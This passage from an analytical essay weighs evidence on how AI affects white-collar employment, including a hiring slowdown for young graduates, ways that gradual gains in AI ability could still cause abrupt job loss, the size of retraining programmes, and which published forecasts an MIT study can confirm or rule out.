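The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumed trend. If factors unrelated to AI slowed white-collar employment growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, they would explain the whole figure. The researchers mention two such factors, higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic. The drop in entry-level postings is better evidence of AI's influence because it is concentrated in industries that use AI, though technology companies, which also hired heavily during the pandemic, could account for some of it.

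RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US is starting with more than $500 million to help workers change careers, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. That is a reason to want the count confirmed by researchers with no programme to promote, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

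A hiring slowdown can sharply reduce openings for young people while total employment barely changes. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 100 of them leave each year, and employers normally replace them with 100 recent graduates. If employers want 2% fewer staff, they can hire 80 graduates instead. Nobody loses a job, so unemployment among experienced workers doesn't rise, but a fifth of the openings for graduates disappear. This fits both the payroll study and the studies that found no overall effect. The evidence is therefore now fairly good that something has reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but how much of the reduction is due to AI remains uncertain.

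### How gradual progress could cause abrupt job loss

Mertens and colleagues infer gradual automation from gradual gains in ability, but employers' decisions can bunch together even when models improve smoothly.

This could happen, for example, if the cost of adoption falls. In the earlier example, models with a 70% success rate pay off only for firms with at least 1,390 tasks a year. If the set-up price drops to $10,000, all firms with between 280 and 1,390 tasks a year gain a reason to adopt at the same time, even though the models haven't improved. If most firms in an industry are in that range, their workers face something close to a crashing wave.

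Reliability can have the same effect. An employer may keep every reviewer until errors are so rare that checking costs more than it saves, and then stop checking. A small improvement in the model would then remove a large amount of work. The effect is greatest when many employers use the same model and face similar costs from errors, because they would all stop checking after the same release.

Firms may also copy one another. Suppose 14 of 100 competitors adopt AI because it already saves them money, and the other 86 will adopt it once 15 firms have, because they fear losing business or their boards start asking questions. If one more firm adopts it, the remaining 85 will too. There is plenty of room for such a rush. Krass cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives reported that AI had had no impact on their organisation's employment or productivity.

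If AI has become able to do more of an employer's work over several years, a recession could bring the delayed job losses within months. In normal times, an employer that wants to avoid layoffs can shrink only as fast as people leave. When orders collapse, it lays people off anyway, and when orders recover, it may rehire only for the work that AI can't do. But a recession can also delay automation, because firms short of cash postpone spending on new systems.

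Firms also adopt AI at different times because they pay different wages, handle different volumes of work and face different penalties for mistakes. Thompson and Saccocio therefore expect automation to arrive "task by task and firm by firm". Regulation and old software slow some employers more than others. No study described here has found that AI caused a sudden, industry-wide collapse in employment.

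In MIT FutureTech's own work on cost, however, Fleming and colleagues expect significant disruption at first, as firms automate the work that is already profitable to automate. A slower phase would follow, in which further automation has to wait for costs to fall or for suppliers to serve more firms. The researchers estimate that in the slower phase AI would destroy fewer jobs each year than the economy normally loses. Thompson told MIT IDE, the university's digital economy initiative, that even if computer vision costs fell by 20% a year, adjustment would still take decades. Language models need less customisation, so their first phase could affect more work and their second could be much shorter.

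### Whether there are several years to prepare

Mertens and colleagues tell governments, firms and workers that they have a "limited but potentially valuable window of several years" to adapt. The estimate rests on the gradual rise in AI's success rates, which is only a partial guide to when jobs will disappear, because the timing also depends on prices, recessions and what other firms do.

The warning is also much more useful to some workers than to others. An experienced accountant who notices AI getting better at her job can specialise, move into management or plan for retirement. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030, when frontier models will succeed at about 94% of 90-minute written tasks if the MIT trend holds. The student has to choose a subject now, and the payroll and Census figures suggest that hiring in exposed fields has already weakened. People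 entering the labor market may have lost some of their time to adapt before the study appeared.

Programmes also take time to build. RAISE US is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade, and that only about one in seven of them could move to a growing one with little or no retraining. Divided among those 11 million workers, $500 million is about $45 each. A few years is enough to find out which kinds of training work, but probably not to provide them to everyone who needs them.

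The authors also advise preparing for broad change instead of concentrating on a few hard-hit occupations. Their results support this as far as AI's ability is concerned, since few kinds of written work would be safe to retrain for.

Job losses may be much more concentrated than AI's abilities, though. The payroll gap is confined to young workers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that demand has fallen for freelance writing and translation but risen 24% for machine-learning programming. Ramírez and colleagues expect declines mainly in office support, retail and transport, but expect more than 70% of all workers to need some new skills. Most people's work could therefore change, while a much smaller group loses their jobs.

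Broad programs, such as unemployment insurance and retraining grants open to anyone who loses work, are still the better choice for support that takes years to set up, because nobody can yet say which occupations will suffer most. Help for new graduates can start now, since the evidence of harm is strongest for them. Employers who stop hiring beginners will also have fewer experienced people later to check what AI produces, a problem that a subsidy for first jobs could address but retraining doesn't solve.

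Fleming and colleagues also call for better data on which jobs disappear and who loses them. Such data would be especially important if jobs disappear through hiring freezes, which leave no layoff notices to count. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, wants governments to keep employment high by spending revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Much of that work is physical or personal, so it is less exposed to AI than desk work.

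### Which forecasts the study constrains

Dario Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, according to the Chicago Booth Review. The MIT study neither supports nor refutes this. Success rates of 88–97% by 2030 would be high enough for employers to reorganise much junior work, but employers could also use AI to produce more with the same staff.

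The same is true of scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, drew on them to report that a fifth of white-collar jobs could be lost within four years. That would mean losing about 5.4% a year. In Burning Glass's data, white-collar employment has fallen by about 0.6% a year since April 2023, so the decline would have to become roughly nine times as fast. A recession or a sharp fall in adoption costs might cause that, but the success–duration curve contains no information about either.

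The study also can't test McKinsey's estimate that 6 million to 16 million workers may need new occupations. That estimate depends on how quickly firms adopt automation and how adoption changes their demand for labor, and the study measured neither.

The study counts against forecasts that rely on AI failing at particular kinds of written work. Success fell only a little as tasks got longer, which makes it harder to argue that AI will take over short emails but not long reports. The results for management, finance and administration conflict with forecasts that AI will affect programmers but not most other office workers. The evidence is weaker for long projects in which people must gather information and revise their plans, because the exercises did not include that work.

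The study's findings also make very fast, complete automation of office work less likely, but only if models keep improving at the pace measured up to August 2025. Later evidence suggests faster progress. Large job losses wouldn't require near-perfect models, because an employer can cut a team of ten to six and keep the six to check the work.
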